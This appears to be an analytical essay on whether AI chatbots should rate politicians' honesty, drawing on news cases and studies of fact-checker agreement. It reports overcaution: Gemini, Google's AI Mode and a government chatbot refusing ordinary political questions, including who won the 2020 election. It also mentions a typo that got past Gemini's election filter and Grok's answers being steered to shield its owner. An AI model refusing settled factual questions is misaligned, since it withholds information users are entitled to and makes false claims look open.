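Refusing to judge the speaker also helps people who deceive often, because each statement is assessed without regard to their record. If a politician makes twenty false claims a day, users will ask about one or two of them, and each user will learn that one claim was false but not that there were nineteen others. A careful colleague who makes one mistake a year gets the same treatment for that mistake. Journalists could collect the verdicts and publish the pattern, but the system would then depend on others to do the work it declined.

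### Google's limits on Gemini

Companies have mostly refused questions by topic or by name, a blunter approach than declining to rate a person. In December 2023, Google announced that it would restrict Gemini's responses to election-related queries. It later said that users rely on it for accurate information about candidates, voting and results, and that the new technology can make mistakes as news breaks. In March 2024, Google extended the limits to India and then to other countries. TechCrunch noted that this came days after the Indian government issued an advisory requiring companies to get permission before launching new AI models, and found that a query with a typo could get past the block.

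Gemini treated the two main American candidates alike, declining both "tell me about President Biden" and "who is Donald Trump", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. When Fox News tried other questions, Gemini would not explain the difference between the Republican and Democratic parties or describe the economy under Biden. It also declined to discuss the July 2024 attempt on Trump's life.

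Other refusals were lopsided. 404 Media's *Google's Gemini AI Doesn't Want to Talk About Palestine* reported that Gemini would answer "where is Israel?" but not "where is Palestine?".

Google kept the limits long after the 2024 election. TechCrunch's *Google still limits how Gemini answers political questions* (2025) found in March 2025 that Gemini still avoided political questions that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would answer. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found that by June 2026 Gemini and AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google's search engine, were responding to election queries, though default search results still left out AI answers. Google's September statement, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026), promised voting information and live results in the Gemini app and did not mention the old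 restrictions. Some limits may remain in Brazil, where Jornal Já's *Eleições 2026* (2026) reported the same month that Gemini still blocked questions about candidates, but that report relied on quotations without a named source.

Then, on 28 October 2026, days before the midterms, AI Mode would not name the winner of the 2020 presidential election. Katz (2026) reported in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* that it sent users to the National Archives and the Federal Election Commission, while the separate Gemini app named Joe Biden. AI Mode did name Trump as the winner in 2016, and by that evening it was naming Biden again for 2020. Google said that the system checks election answers against news coverage or Associated Press results for recent races and historical records for older ones, and that 2020 had fallen into a "technical gap". This explanation is plausible,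 because some 2022 Senate races had the same problem. But Molloy (2026) pointed out in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* that reporters who connected through other countries got direct answers, and that outsiders can't tell whether a refusal is a glitch or a decision.

Whatever the cause, the refusal by Google's AI to say who won the 2020 election was not neutral in its effect. Bickerton (2026) noted in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* that Trump has repeatedly said the election was rigged and that courts have repeatedly rejected this. Declining to answer a settled question makes it look open, which helps whoever is wrong about it.

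In all these cases, users lost ordinary information, such as who a president is, how two parties differ, or who won an election. A system that judged statements and never people would have answered all of those questions. Gemini's history is therefore good evidence against refusing whole topics. It is relevant to declining to rate someone's honesty only because it shows that a company's filter may block far more than its reasons justify.

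Bernard notes that Gemini's main competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, now count such refusals to discuss certain political topics against a model when they measure bias. Refusing doesn't always protect a company from officials either, since Missouri's attorney general pursued Microsoft over a chatbot ranking of presidents that Copilot had reportedly declined to produce.

### Names that ChatGPT would not write

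In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. They soon found other names that did the same, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake, and ChatGPT could write the name again within days. The company did not publish a list of the other names or its reasons for blocking them.

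Some names were probably blocked because ChatGPT had made false claims about those people. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT said he had been convicted in a bribery case in which he was the whistleblower. ChatGPT also invented a sexual harassment allegation against Turley, an American law professor, and cited a nonexistent newspaper article. Blocking a name stops the chatbot from repeating such claims, which helps people in Hood's position.

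The blocked names included two law professors, a mayor, a television journalist and an Italian data protection official, so the blocks don't appear to have favoured a political party. They may have favoured people with a public platform. Hood and Turley had both complained in public, and a schoolteacher with the same problem would have had more trouble getting the company's attention. The blocks were also crude. ChatGPT could not check a true statement about Hood or Turley, summarise Turley's legal writing, or help an unrelated Brian Hood with his CV.

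### Brazil's ban on ranking candidates

Brazil has tried to legally require something close to the refusal this position recommends. In March 2026 its electoral court barred chatbots from recommending candidates, ranking them or giving opinions on them, even when a user asks, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). The ban covers candidates' merits in general, not only their honesty.

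The chatbots did not reliably comply. The Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) has been asking seven of them, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, voters' questions. In August, Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026) reported ITS Rio's finding that the chatbots ranked politicians in 90% of cases. In late September, The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters, then pick one* (2026) described chatbots that declined to choose a candidate and then chose one. A developer who promises never to rate people would need to test the whole answer, because a chatbot can refuse in its opening sentence and still rate people later.

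An answer that recommends no candidate still has to name the candidates in some order. A study by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university, found that chatbots named President Lula before his rival Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, cautioned that this is not a sign of political preference. Lula was the sitting president, and many human writers would have named him first too.

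## The case for describing a person's record without a score

When a user asks whether a senator is honest, an AI system could describe the senator's record. It would list the statements that turned out to be false, with the date, subject and a link to the evidence for each. It would also include how much of the record anyone has checked. The user would then decide how far to trust the senator.

Describing a person's record gives users relevant evidence when the claim itself can't be checked. If a senator describes a private meeting with the president, for example, an AI system can report that the senator has described four earlier meetings and that other people in the room contradicted three of those accounts. The system can also tell users that a politician has repeated a false claim for years.

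Describing a person's record also means nobody has to decide how many false statistics equal one broken promise. A description can include both, and readers can weigh them for their own purposes. A voter may care a great deal about a senator's broken promises, while an editor deciding whether to print the senator's account of a meeting probably doesn't.

Mistakes are easier to find in a description, too. If the system attributes someone else's false statement to a senator, her score might drop from 68 to 65 and nobody would know why. In a description, the mistake is a sentence with a date and a link, which the senator's staff can point to. This only helps if the sources are real, and ChatGPT has cited a nonexistent newspaper article against Jonathan Turley.

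Describing a person's record without a score has drawbacks. A television producer choosing among twenty possible guests may not read twenty descriptions, and would find twenty numbers much easier to use. Private people also need protection from accurate descriptions, since a list of a schoolteacher's mistakes could harm the teacher even if the system reported that it had found too few statements to support any conclusion. The case for describing records is strongest for people with public power and a long public record.

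### ChatGPT on three presidents

Early versions of ChatGPT gave answers that sounded like descriptions but contained almost no information. The GDELT Project, which monitors news coverage around the world, asked ChatGPT whether Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Barack Obama were truthful, and whether each was a reliable source. All six answers, published in an undated post titled *ChatGPT Experiments*, began with the same disclaimer that ChatGPT had no personal opinions and called the question subjective.

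ChatGPT gave the most even-handed answer on whether Biden was truthful. According to that answer, fact-checkers had found some of his statements false or misleading, while others thought he was truthful and had made any errors in good faith. But it included no specific statement, date or fact-checker, so with the name changed it would fit almost any politician who has held office for long.

The answers about the other two presidents were less balanced. ChatGPT said Trump was known for false or misleading statements, though some people believed he had been taken out of context. It said Obama was generally known for "honesty and integrity" and attributed some of the criticism of him to politics. It didn't mention his assurance that Americans could keep their health plans.

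The contrast between Trump and Obama may well reflect their records, but a reader of these answers couldn't tell whether the two men differed in accuracy or only in how the press wrote about them. A few specific, dated statements would have let the reader investigate.

Calling the question subjective didn't help either. People can reasonably disagree about how much a false statement should count against a president, but whether he made the statement and whether it was false are questions of fact. ChatGPT could have answered those questions and let the user decide how much any false statements should count.

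### One senator, three answers

Suppose fact-checkers have examined 40 statements by a fictional Senator Harrow since 2019 and found 14 of them false, mostly about the budget.

| Subject | Checked | True | Partly true | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal budget | 16 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Immigration | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Health | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Everything else | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

A user asks an AI system whether Senator Harrow is honest. Five of her 11 false budget statements repeat one claim, that a 2023 tax cut paid for itself. She made that claim three times after official figures had contradicted it. She has publicly corrected two of her three errors on other subjects.

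A system that scores people might answer, "Senator Harrow scores 65 out of 100 for truthfulness." That score is easy to remember and to compare with other senators' scores. It gives full marks to the 26 statements that were at least partly true. If the developer had given half marks for partly true statements, she would have scored 51. If the developer had counted the repeated tax claim only once, she would have scored 72. The user sees only the 65 and doesn't know that the other scores were possible.

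The score of 65 is also a poor guide to her accuracy on any particular subject. Only 31% of her checked budget statements were at least partly true, compared with 88% of her other checked statements. A user who relied on the score would trust her next deficit figure too much and her next statement about hospitals too little.

A system that judges only statements would say, "I don't rate people's honesty, but I can check anything the senator has said." If the user wants to check her latest deficit figure, this may produce the best of the three answers, since the system can compare the figure with official data. But a user with no particular statement in mind learns nothing. One who asks about her claim about the tax cut learns that it is false, but not that she kept making it after the figures came out.

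A system that describes the record could answer:

> Fact-checkers have examined 40 of Senator Harrow's statements since 2019 and found 14 false. Of the 16 about the federal budget, 11 were false. Five of those repeated her claim that the 2023 tax cut paid for itself, and she made three of the five after official figures contradicted it. Of the 24 on other subjects, three were false, and she has corrected two of them. Fact-checkers tend to pick statements that look doubtful, so these numbers don't show how often she says something false. They also don't show whether she believed what she said.

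Each sentence about her statements would link to the fact-checks behind it. Readers wondering about the deficit or about hospitals could both use this answer, and they would rightly trust her to different degrees. The answer doesn't show whether 14 false statements out of 40 is unusual for a senator. A table of scores would seem to show that, but the comparison would be fair only if fact-checkers had chosen every senator's statements in the same way.

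The description also reveals the score, because anyone who reads "14 of 40" can work out the 65. Leaving out the totals would prevent this, but readers might then judge her whole record by the tax cut, the most memorable item. Giving the totals alongside the breakdown by subject seems better, even though some readers will remember only the totals.

### What developers' published rules imply

Several AI companies have published rules for how their models should behave. The rules covered here deal with politics, fairness and honesty, but they don't directly address whether a model should rate a named person's truthfulness, so readers have to infer an answer from more general passages.

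Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour the company wants. They ask Claude to be fair to people across the political spectrum, to give balanced information on political questions, and generally to avoid unsolicited political opinions. They also ask it to be accurate and comprehensive on politically sensitive topics, and they count "epistemic cowardice", giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or to placate people, as a breach of honesty. They mention defamation among the concerns that call for particular delicacy, but they don't tell Claude to refuse questions that raise these concerns.

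These passages seem to favour describing a person's record without scoring it. Refusing to discuss Senator Harrow's 14 false statements would be hard to reconcile with the aim of being comprehensive. A bare score would fit poorly with two other aims in the document, that Claude convey no more confidence than it has and that it help users reach conclusions through their own reasoning. Askell and colleagues also suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the reply that works best as a policy for all of them. A sourced account of Harrow's record would be useful to each of the people who might ask about her, such as her supporters, her opponents, a student or a member of her staff.

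But the constitution doesn't rule out the alternatives. It discourages unsolicited political opinions, and a user who asks for a rating has solicited one. Claude could also decline to say whether Harrow is honest without breaking the constitution's honesty rules, as long as it didn't pretend to have no opinion. Businesses that build products on Claude can turn off some defaults, including balance on controversial topics. Anthropic also writes more specific guidelines and doesn't publish all of them, so it may already have an unpublished rule on this.

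The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, includes a fairness rule that a model should apply the same standards to similar cases (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a user asks the model to grade a proof of the Pythagorean theorem by a student named Mike, then submits the same proof under the name Maria. The model should give both the same grade. In another, a user asks how scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, vary by ethnicity and parental education. The model should look up the figures and add context, and a refusal counts as a violation.

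By extension, a model should describe two senators with the same record in the same terms, and it shouldn't withhold a record just because the subject is sensitive. The model does give a grade in the example of Mike and Maria, but there it has the whole proof in front of it. Nobody has Harrow's whole record, so the example doesn't support giving Harrow a score.

OpenAI's rule on legal, medical and financial advice comes closer to describing a record. Under the rule, the model should give users information and leave definitive advice to professionals. In the approved answer to a user who asks whether to buy a company's stock, the model declines to say, then offers to look up analysts' reports and set out the case for and against. An answer about Harrow could work in much the same way. The comparison is limited because the rule is meant for questions that users can take to a licensed professional,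 and nobody is licensed to judge a senator's honesty.

According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version of the Model Spec had rules headed "Assume an objective point of view" and "No topic is off limits", though the second had exceptions. Those headings also suggest that an AI system should discuss a politician's record, but they don't settle whether an objective answer could include a score.

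xAI publishes instructions that it gives its chatbot, Grok, and these have changed quickly. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that new instructions told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect views if it could substantiate them. A copy of the instructions posted online, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), also told Grok to search for sources representing all parties when a question was controversial.

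Grok's description of Senator Harrow under these instructions would have depended on whether it treated a fact-checker's ruling as a "subjective viewpoint". If it did, it might have discounted all 14 "false" ratings. It could have gone back to the budget figures instead, which would have been slower but produced a better answer. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* described one change to the instructions on 11 July and a return to an earlier version on 15 July, so a user could have received two different accounts of the same senator in one week.

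When users asked Grok 4 what it thought, it also sometimes searched for what xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, might have said, according to an xAI explanation quoted by Willison (2025). xAI then instructed the model to rely on independent analysis. Before that fix, a user who asked whether one of Musk's opponents was honest might have received an answer close to Musk's own view.

Often the public can't see the instructions. On 29 September 2026, the US government launched a chatbot at America.gov that runs on Google's Gemini and Grok. On its first day, it told users that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won. The next day it declined to answer the same question, calling it political commentary, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).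 It still told users that Trump was wrong to say the country had its worst inflation ever under Biden.

The refusals were also inconsistent. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chatbot refused to answer Lotz at about 9:15 that morning but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. It was answering Lotz again by the time the article came out that afternoon. A former government technology official suggested that some factual questions fall so close to a model's threshold for refusing political questions that chance decides whether it answers. Another expert agreed that chance could explain the inconsistency but said the chatbot's instructions might also be steering answers to suit the president or his party. Outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was right without seeing those instructions.

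These users were asking about events, not about anyone's honesty. But a chatbot that sometimes treats who won an election as political commentary could easily do the same with a list of a president's false statements. A developer who wants a model to describe people's records would have to tell it that documented statements are facts it may report, and test whether it reports them for politicians of both parties.

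### Whether a summary is a score in disguise

A writer can easily make Senator Harrow look dishonest without writing a false sentence, by reporting that fact-checkers have caught her in 14 false statements and that she kept repeating one of them after official figures contradicted it. The writer could just as easily make her look reliable, by reporting that fact-checkers found most of her statements at least partly true, that only 3 of the 24 they checked on subjects other than the budget were false, and that she corrected two of those. Either account gives readers a verdict about as firm as a score, though they may not realise they have been given one.

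Mary misled her boyfriend about Valentino in the same way, by choosing which true thing to tell him. Askell and colleagues include "selective emphasis" among the methods Claude should never use to create a false impression. That is a good rule, but someone still has to decide what the right emphasis is.

The system could describe every politician's record in a fixed format, with the same order and wording each time. It would report the number of statements checked, who checked them, the results by subject, the false claims repeated most often, any corrections, and what is missing from the record. If the developer published the format, anyone could compare the answers for two senators and see whether one had received gentler treatment.

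A description would still require judgment. Somebody has to decide whether taxes and spending are one subject or two, and splitting them would make Harrow's inaccuracies about the budget look less like a pattern. Listing corrections helps politicians who admit mistakes, which seems fair, but it also helps those whose staff issue a quiet correction that few people see. These choices resemble the choice of weights in a score, but readers of a description can see how the system grouped the statements and regroup them, which they couldn't do if they saw only "65".

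Scores do make deliberate omissions easier to spot. According to PolitiFact, X users discovered in February 2025 that someone had manipulated Grok's answers about spreaders of misinformation so that it wouldn't name Musk. In a public table that scored every well-known figure, a missing name would be obvious. A chatbot that writes a new description for each user could leave out a senator's worst statement for months before anyone noticed. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing standard descriptions of prominent politicians, which journalists could check for omissions.

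A description of a person's record gives readers more to check than a number does. The objection is still partly right, because a description contains judgements about what matters, and a developer who calls it neutral is claiming too much.

### When the record is lopsided

An even-handed tone can also mislead. Suppose 38 of Senator Harrow's 40 checked statements were false, compared with 2 of 40 for a colleague. A chatbot could truthfully say that both senators have faced criticism over their accuracy and that both have defenders. Critics of journalism call this false balance. It would make the two records sound alike, which would help Harrow.

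*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on an earlier version of OpenAI's rules, says that institutions that don't want to look biased often present both sides vaguely. It argues that this isn't good enough when the stakes are high, and that models should separate claims of fact from value judgements. The number of false budget statements Harrow has made is a matter of fact. Whether voters should forgive them because she supports a good cause is a value judgement, so a chatbot has reason to set out both sides.

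Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, found that Gemini offered both left-wing and right-wing positions in more than 90% of its answers to a set of political questions. Presenting both sides may be sensible when the question is what taxes should be, but it would be a mistake when the question is whether a senator quoted the deficit correctly. Askell and colleagues draw a similar line when they ask Claude to represent multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, which leaves no obvious reason to invent a second side when the figures are clear.

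A system that leaves out a score must therefore still state conclusions. If 38 of 40 checked statements were false, it should begin by saying that nearly all of the statements fact-checkers examined were false. If a user asks which of the two senators has more documented falsehoods, it should name Harrow.

A critic could fairly reply that calling 38 false statements out of 40 a terrible record amounts to rating Harrow herself. The distinction is thin when a record is that extreme, because every reader will draw the same conclusion about her. The wording still matters a little, since calling her checked statements false doesn't accuse her of lying. The distinction matters much more for the many politicians with mixed records. A writer can describe those records without deciding whether a senator with 14 false statements out of 40 is less truthful than one with 12, but a scoring formula would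 have to rank one above the other.

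## How far fact-checkers agree with one another, and AI systems with them

A rating of a person can't be more reliable than the ratings of individual claims it is based on. Every answer about Senator Harrow relied on fact-checkers' finding that 14 of her 40 statements were false. If another organisation had checked the same 40 statements and found 9 or 20 false, both the score and the description would have changed.

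A large sample averages out careless mistakes, but it doesn't help when one fact-checker is consistently stricter than another, or when two of them draw the line between misleading and false in different places. Researchers have looked for such differences by comparing verdicts on claims that more than one fact-checker rated.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of claims on which two checkers give the same verdict. It can make checkers look more reliable than they are, because two people who call nearly everything false will usually agree even if neither looks at the evidence. Fact-checkers do call most claims they check false. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found that only 11% of PolitiFact's articles, and 29% of those on the rumour-checking site Snopes, rated a claim true or mostly true.

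Researchers therefore often report *kappa*, a measure of agreement between raters after removing the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two checkers review the same 100 claims. Each calls 85 of them false and 15 true, and they give the same verdict on 80. If they had handed out those verdicts at random, both would have said "false" 72.25% of the time (0.85 × 0.85) and both would have said "true" 2.25% of the time (0.15 × 0.15). So chance alone would have produced 74.5% agreement. The checkers beat chance by 5.5 percentage points out of a possible 25.5, and kappa is the ratio of the two:

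kappa = (80 − 74.5) / (100 − 74.5) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In this example, both checkers called 75 claims false and five true. On the other 20, one checker said "true" and the other said "false". Although they agreed on 80% of the claims, the pair would be little help to anyone who wanted to know which of a politician's statements were accurate.

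Kappa can also be low when raters agree often, because it depends on the mix of claims. If the two checkers had each called 50 claims false and still agreed on 80, their kappa would have been 0.60. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* reports an extreme case, in which four physicians judged the verdicts of an AI fact-checker. All four agreed in 85% of cases, yet kappa was only 0.16. Nearly all of the AI's verdicts were correct, so the physicians would have agreed very often by chance. Because a low kappa can come from either poor raters or a lopsided set of claims, it helps to know the raw percentage of agreement too.

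In its basic form, kappa also counts all disagreements equally. On PolitiFact's six-step scale, a disagreement between True and Mostly True counts as much as one between True and Pants on Fire. Researchers who care about the size of a disagreement use a weighted version of kappa, or a correlation.

### Organisations that rated the same claims

PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker both rated statements by American presidential candidates before the 2016 election. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, found that both had rated only about one statement in ten. On those, they agreed fairly well about outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less about statements in the middle of the scale, which PolitiFact would call Half True or Mostly False.

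A draft of the study had made headlines the year before. It covered 1,135 ratings by PolitiFact and 240 by the Post, with about 70 statements in common, according to Poynter (2017). The draft's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), put kappa at 0.52 and called this much lower than social scientists accept when they classify data. The headlines said that fact-checkers couldn't agree on what was true, partly because the draft said that 14 of 70 statements had received "two completely opposite ratings".

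When Lim converted both scales to five points, no statement got the best mark from one checker and either of the two worst marks from the other. The "opposite" ratings appeared only when she cut each scale in half. This put Half True and Two Pinocchios in the upper half, and Mostly False and Three Pinocchios in the lower, so a statement that PolitiFact called Mostly False and the Post gave Two Pinocchios counted as a contradiction. Glenn Kessler of the Post told Poynter that the line between Two and Three Pinocchios was fuzzy, and Angie Holan of PolitiFact said that Two Pinocchios could correspond to either Half True or Mostly False. Poynter, which now owns PolitiFact, is not neutral, but it was right on this point.

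Anyone who scores a politician still has to decide where on the scale to separate true from false. Senator Harrow's score of 65 out of 100 counts 11 partly true statements as true. If a stricter organisation had counted them as false, her score would have been 38. The two organisations would have disagreed only on the partly true statements, the kind on which Lim found that fact-checkers disagree most.

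Donald Trump's first term provided more statements to compare, because the Post tried to list every false or misleading claim he made and counted 30,573. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) searched that list for 513 of his statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse, and found 77.4% of them.

The severity of PolitiFact's and The Washington Post's ratings could be compared for 109 statements. The correlation was 0.45, where 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. Agreement was nearly perfect for statements that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but the number of Pinocchios the Post gave to statements PolitiFact rated Half True looked random. Most differences were of a single step on the rating scale. The larger ones mostly involved exaggerations, such as Trump's claim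 to have won awards for environmental protection. The Post gave that claim Four Pinocchios, while PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had once received an award for donating land in New York State.

Markowitz and colleagues report that fact-checkers agreed almost completely on whether a statement was false at all. Only one of 64 statements that PolitiFact rated True or Mostly True was on the Post's list. They also randomly sampled 100 PolitiFact ratings and found that Snopes had covered eight of the statements and FactCheck.org 21, with no contradictions. The four researchers then checked ten statements themselves without using any fact-checker's work. They were unanimous on eight. On each of the other two, one researcher thought the evidence was too ambiguous to call the statement false.

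This is encouraging, but the Post's list could not show every disagreement. It contained only statements that the Post considered false or misleading, so the Post might have overlooked a missing statement or checked it and found it acceptable. The list included only 65% of the statements that PolitiFact rated Half True, compared with about 80% of those it rated more harshly, as one would expect if the Post had found some of PolitiFact's half-truths acceptable.

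### One conflict in 749

Lee and colleagues found that Snopes and PolitiFact gave identical ratings to 521 of 749 matching claims, or 69.6%. They used software to find pairs of articles about the same claim among 11,639 from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, all published between January 2016 and August 2022. The 749 matches were about 6% of the Snopes claims. The researchers then read the 228 pairs with different ratings and sorted them by the reason for the difference.

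| Why the ratings differed | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes used a label that PolitiFact doesn't have, such as Miscaptioned or Satire | 98 |
| The sites focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes called the claim Unproven and PolitiFact called it False, at different times | 13 |
| The ratings contradicted each other | 1 |

They concluded that, after adjusting for "systematic" differences, Snopes and PolitiFact had conflicted on one of 749 claims. The claim concerned what the politician Ben Carson had said about voter fraud. Carson had written that "anyone" caught in it should lose his citizenship and be deported. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact took it to mean any American and rated the claim Mostly False.

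How much this result matters for rating people depends on what the adjustment removed. Dropping the 57 mismatched pairs is clearly right. In one pair, Snopes confirmed that five people died during the Capitol riot of January 2021 and PolitiFact rejected a claim that only one did, so the sites agreed. Translating Snopes's extra labels is also reasonable.

The 59 differences in focus are harder to dismiss. For example, Snopes and PolitiFact both checked a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise, and both found that their salaries had not changed. Snopes rated the claim False, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because the budgets for members' offices had gone up. A scorecard would record two different ratings even though both articles give readers the same facts.

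Someone building a score might therefore set aside the 57 mismatches, count the 98 label differences as agreement, and count the remaining differences as disagreement. The sites then agreed on 619 of 692 claims, or 89%, which seems fairer than 69.6% or nearly 100%. That may still be too high for politicians' claims, since Snopes specialises in internet rumours, which are more often plainly true or false than lines from campaign speeches.

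### Fact-checkers working alone

Agreement is lower when researchers hire individual fact-checkers and give them all the same material. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) hired three experienced freelancers to research 207 news articles. Facebook's systems had selected the articles, mostly because they seemed likely to be false, had spread widely, or dealt with civic matters or health. The freelancers could rate an article true, misleading or false, or say that they couldn't tell.

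All three freelancers gave the same answer for 49.3% of the articles. Two of the three agreed on another 42.0%, and on the remaining 8.7% each gave a different answer. A pair chosen at random would have agreed about 63% of the time, and kappa was 0.38. The freelancers also scored each article's accuracy on a finer scale. These scores had an average correlation of 0.62, which was lower for political articles (0.56) than for the rest (0.69).

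Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the disagreements. The researchers went over a trial batch of 20 articles with the freelancers and found reasoned differences of opinion. Four professional journalists who later rated the same articles agreed with one another about as well as the freelancers had.

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, needed verdicts on popular articles within a day or two of publication, before fact-checking sites were likely to have covered them. They paid professional fact-checkers from national media organisations $10 an article, and usually five of them rated each one as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. The fact-checkers' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.42. Aslett and colleagues call this quite low and suggest that identifying misinformation is hard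 even for professionals.

The disagreement affected the study's main finding, that people who searched online about a false article became more likely to believe it. When the researchers kept only the articles whose majority verdict would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had voted differently, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments. A politician's score could also depend on one person's vote, and readers would rarely find out.

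### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Who rated | What they rated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim | PolitiFact and the Washington Post | About 70 statements by candidates | Kappa 0.52 (2017 draft) |
| Markowitz and colleagues | PolitiFact and the Washington Post | 109 statements by Trump | Correlation 0.45 for severity |
| Lee and colleagues | Snopes and PolitiFact | 749 matched claims | 69.6% identical |
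| Allen and colleagues | Three freelancers | 207 articles | Kappa 0.38 |
| Aslett and colleagues | Usually five professionals | Newly published articles | Kappa 0.42 |

These figures are less contradictory than they look, because the ratings were produced differently. Several people usually decide an organisation's rating, as with PolitiFact's panels of editors, and this reduces the effect of individual quirks. The hired fact-checkers worked alone, and in the trial batch the freelancers had at most half an hour for each article.

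Fact-checking organisations also read one another's work. In April 2021, Snopes rated as Unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated the claim False in an article that cited the one on Snopes. The two verdicts differed, but a reporter who has seen another site's verdict isn't giving an independent opinion. This was less of a problem for Aslett's fact-checkers, who had few published verdicts to consult.

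Agreement also depends on the material being checked. Organisations choose what to check and can drop claims they can't resolve, while the hired fact-checkers had to give an answer on every article they received. An article is also harder to rate than a sentence, because it may put an exaggerated headline above accurate figures, and two careful readers may disagree about which claim is central.

Agreement also depends on the rating scale. Fact-checkers mostly agree when the only choices are "true" and "false", but when there are several steps in between, they often choose ratings one step apart. A researcher can report this as substantial agreement or as frequent disagreement.

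An AI system that rated people on a sample of everything they say would face conditions closer to those of the hired fact-checkers. It couldn't restrict itself to claims that are easy to settle, and no panel of editors would review thousands of verdicts. But much of what politicians say is routine, accurate and undisputed, so raw agreement might well be high even if agreement on the disputed statements were low. Those disputed statements would do the most to distinguish one politician from another.

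Fact-checkers also rarely rate the same statement. Lim found a second rating for about a tenth of statements, and Lee and colleagues found one for about 6% of claims. Most ratings on a PolitiFact scorecard therefore cannot be compared with another organisation's. This evidence comes mainly from American news and politics, and fact-checkers elsewhere may agree more or less often.

### Whether agreement shows accuracy

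Two fact-checkers can agree and both be wrong, a problem political scientists debated in the journal *Critical Review*. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as if it contained only one, and that they rate predictions before the events have happened. They attributed both habits to an assumption that facts are never open to interpretation and so can't be the subject of genuine political disagreement.

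Suppose Senator Harrow says that the deficit doubled because of opponents of the 2023 tax cut. Public records can show whether the deficit doubled, but economists could argue for years about why. A single verdict on the statement combines these two questions. A second fact-checker who combined them in the same way would reach the same verdict, but their agreement would not make it any more correct.

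In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replied that Uscinski and Butler had committed the kind of selective sampling they criticised, because they drew examples from outlets that don't check facts regularly or consistently. She also presented a study in which fact-checkers were highly consistent with one another, and argued that they have an important role as long as unambiguous deception continues. According to Poynter, her data came from checks of television advertisements in the 2008 and 2012 campaigns, and she treated every degree of inaccuracy as the same. She told Poynter she did this because the scales of PolitiFact and the Post didn't correspond.

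In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, Uscinski (2015) replied to Amazeen that agreement among fact-checkers could as easily come from shared political biases as from common access to the truth. He also complained that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about causes or the future.

Uscinski is right that if most fact-checkers leaned the same way politically, they could agree with one another and still be unfair to the other side. But the later studies fit his explanation rather badly. Shared bias should have the most influence where the evidence is ambiguous, so fact-checkers with the same bias should agree at least as much about half-truths as about blatant falsehoods. Lim and Markowitz both found less agreement about half-truths. Shared bias also doesn't explain why the freelancers agreed less about political articles than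 about others. The simplest explanation is that fact-checkers follow the evidence when it is clear and differ when it isn't.

Allen and colleagues asked 1,128 Americans to rate the same articles after reading only the headline and opening. The average rating from a dozen people, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, matched the fact-checkers' ratings about as closely as the fact-checkers matched one another. So the fact-checkers' verdicts were not unique to a liberal profession. But Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did. That difference alone can't show whether Republicans judged the articles less accurately or the fact-checkers leaned towards the Democrats.

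The objection about causes and predictions is stronger. Lee and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Marietta, Barker and Bowser compared three fact-checkers on contested subjects. The fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt, and only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism. A rating of a person could avoid part of this problem by leaving out claims about causes, but those are often the claims that matter most to voters.

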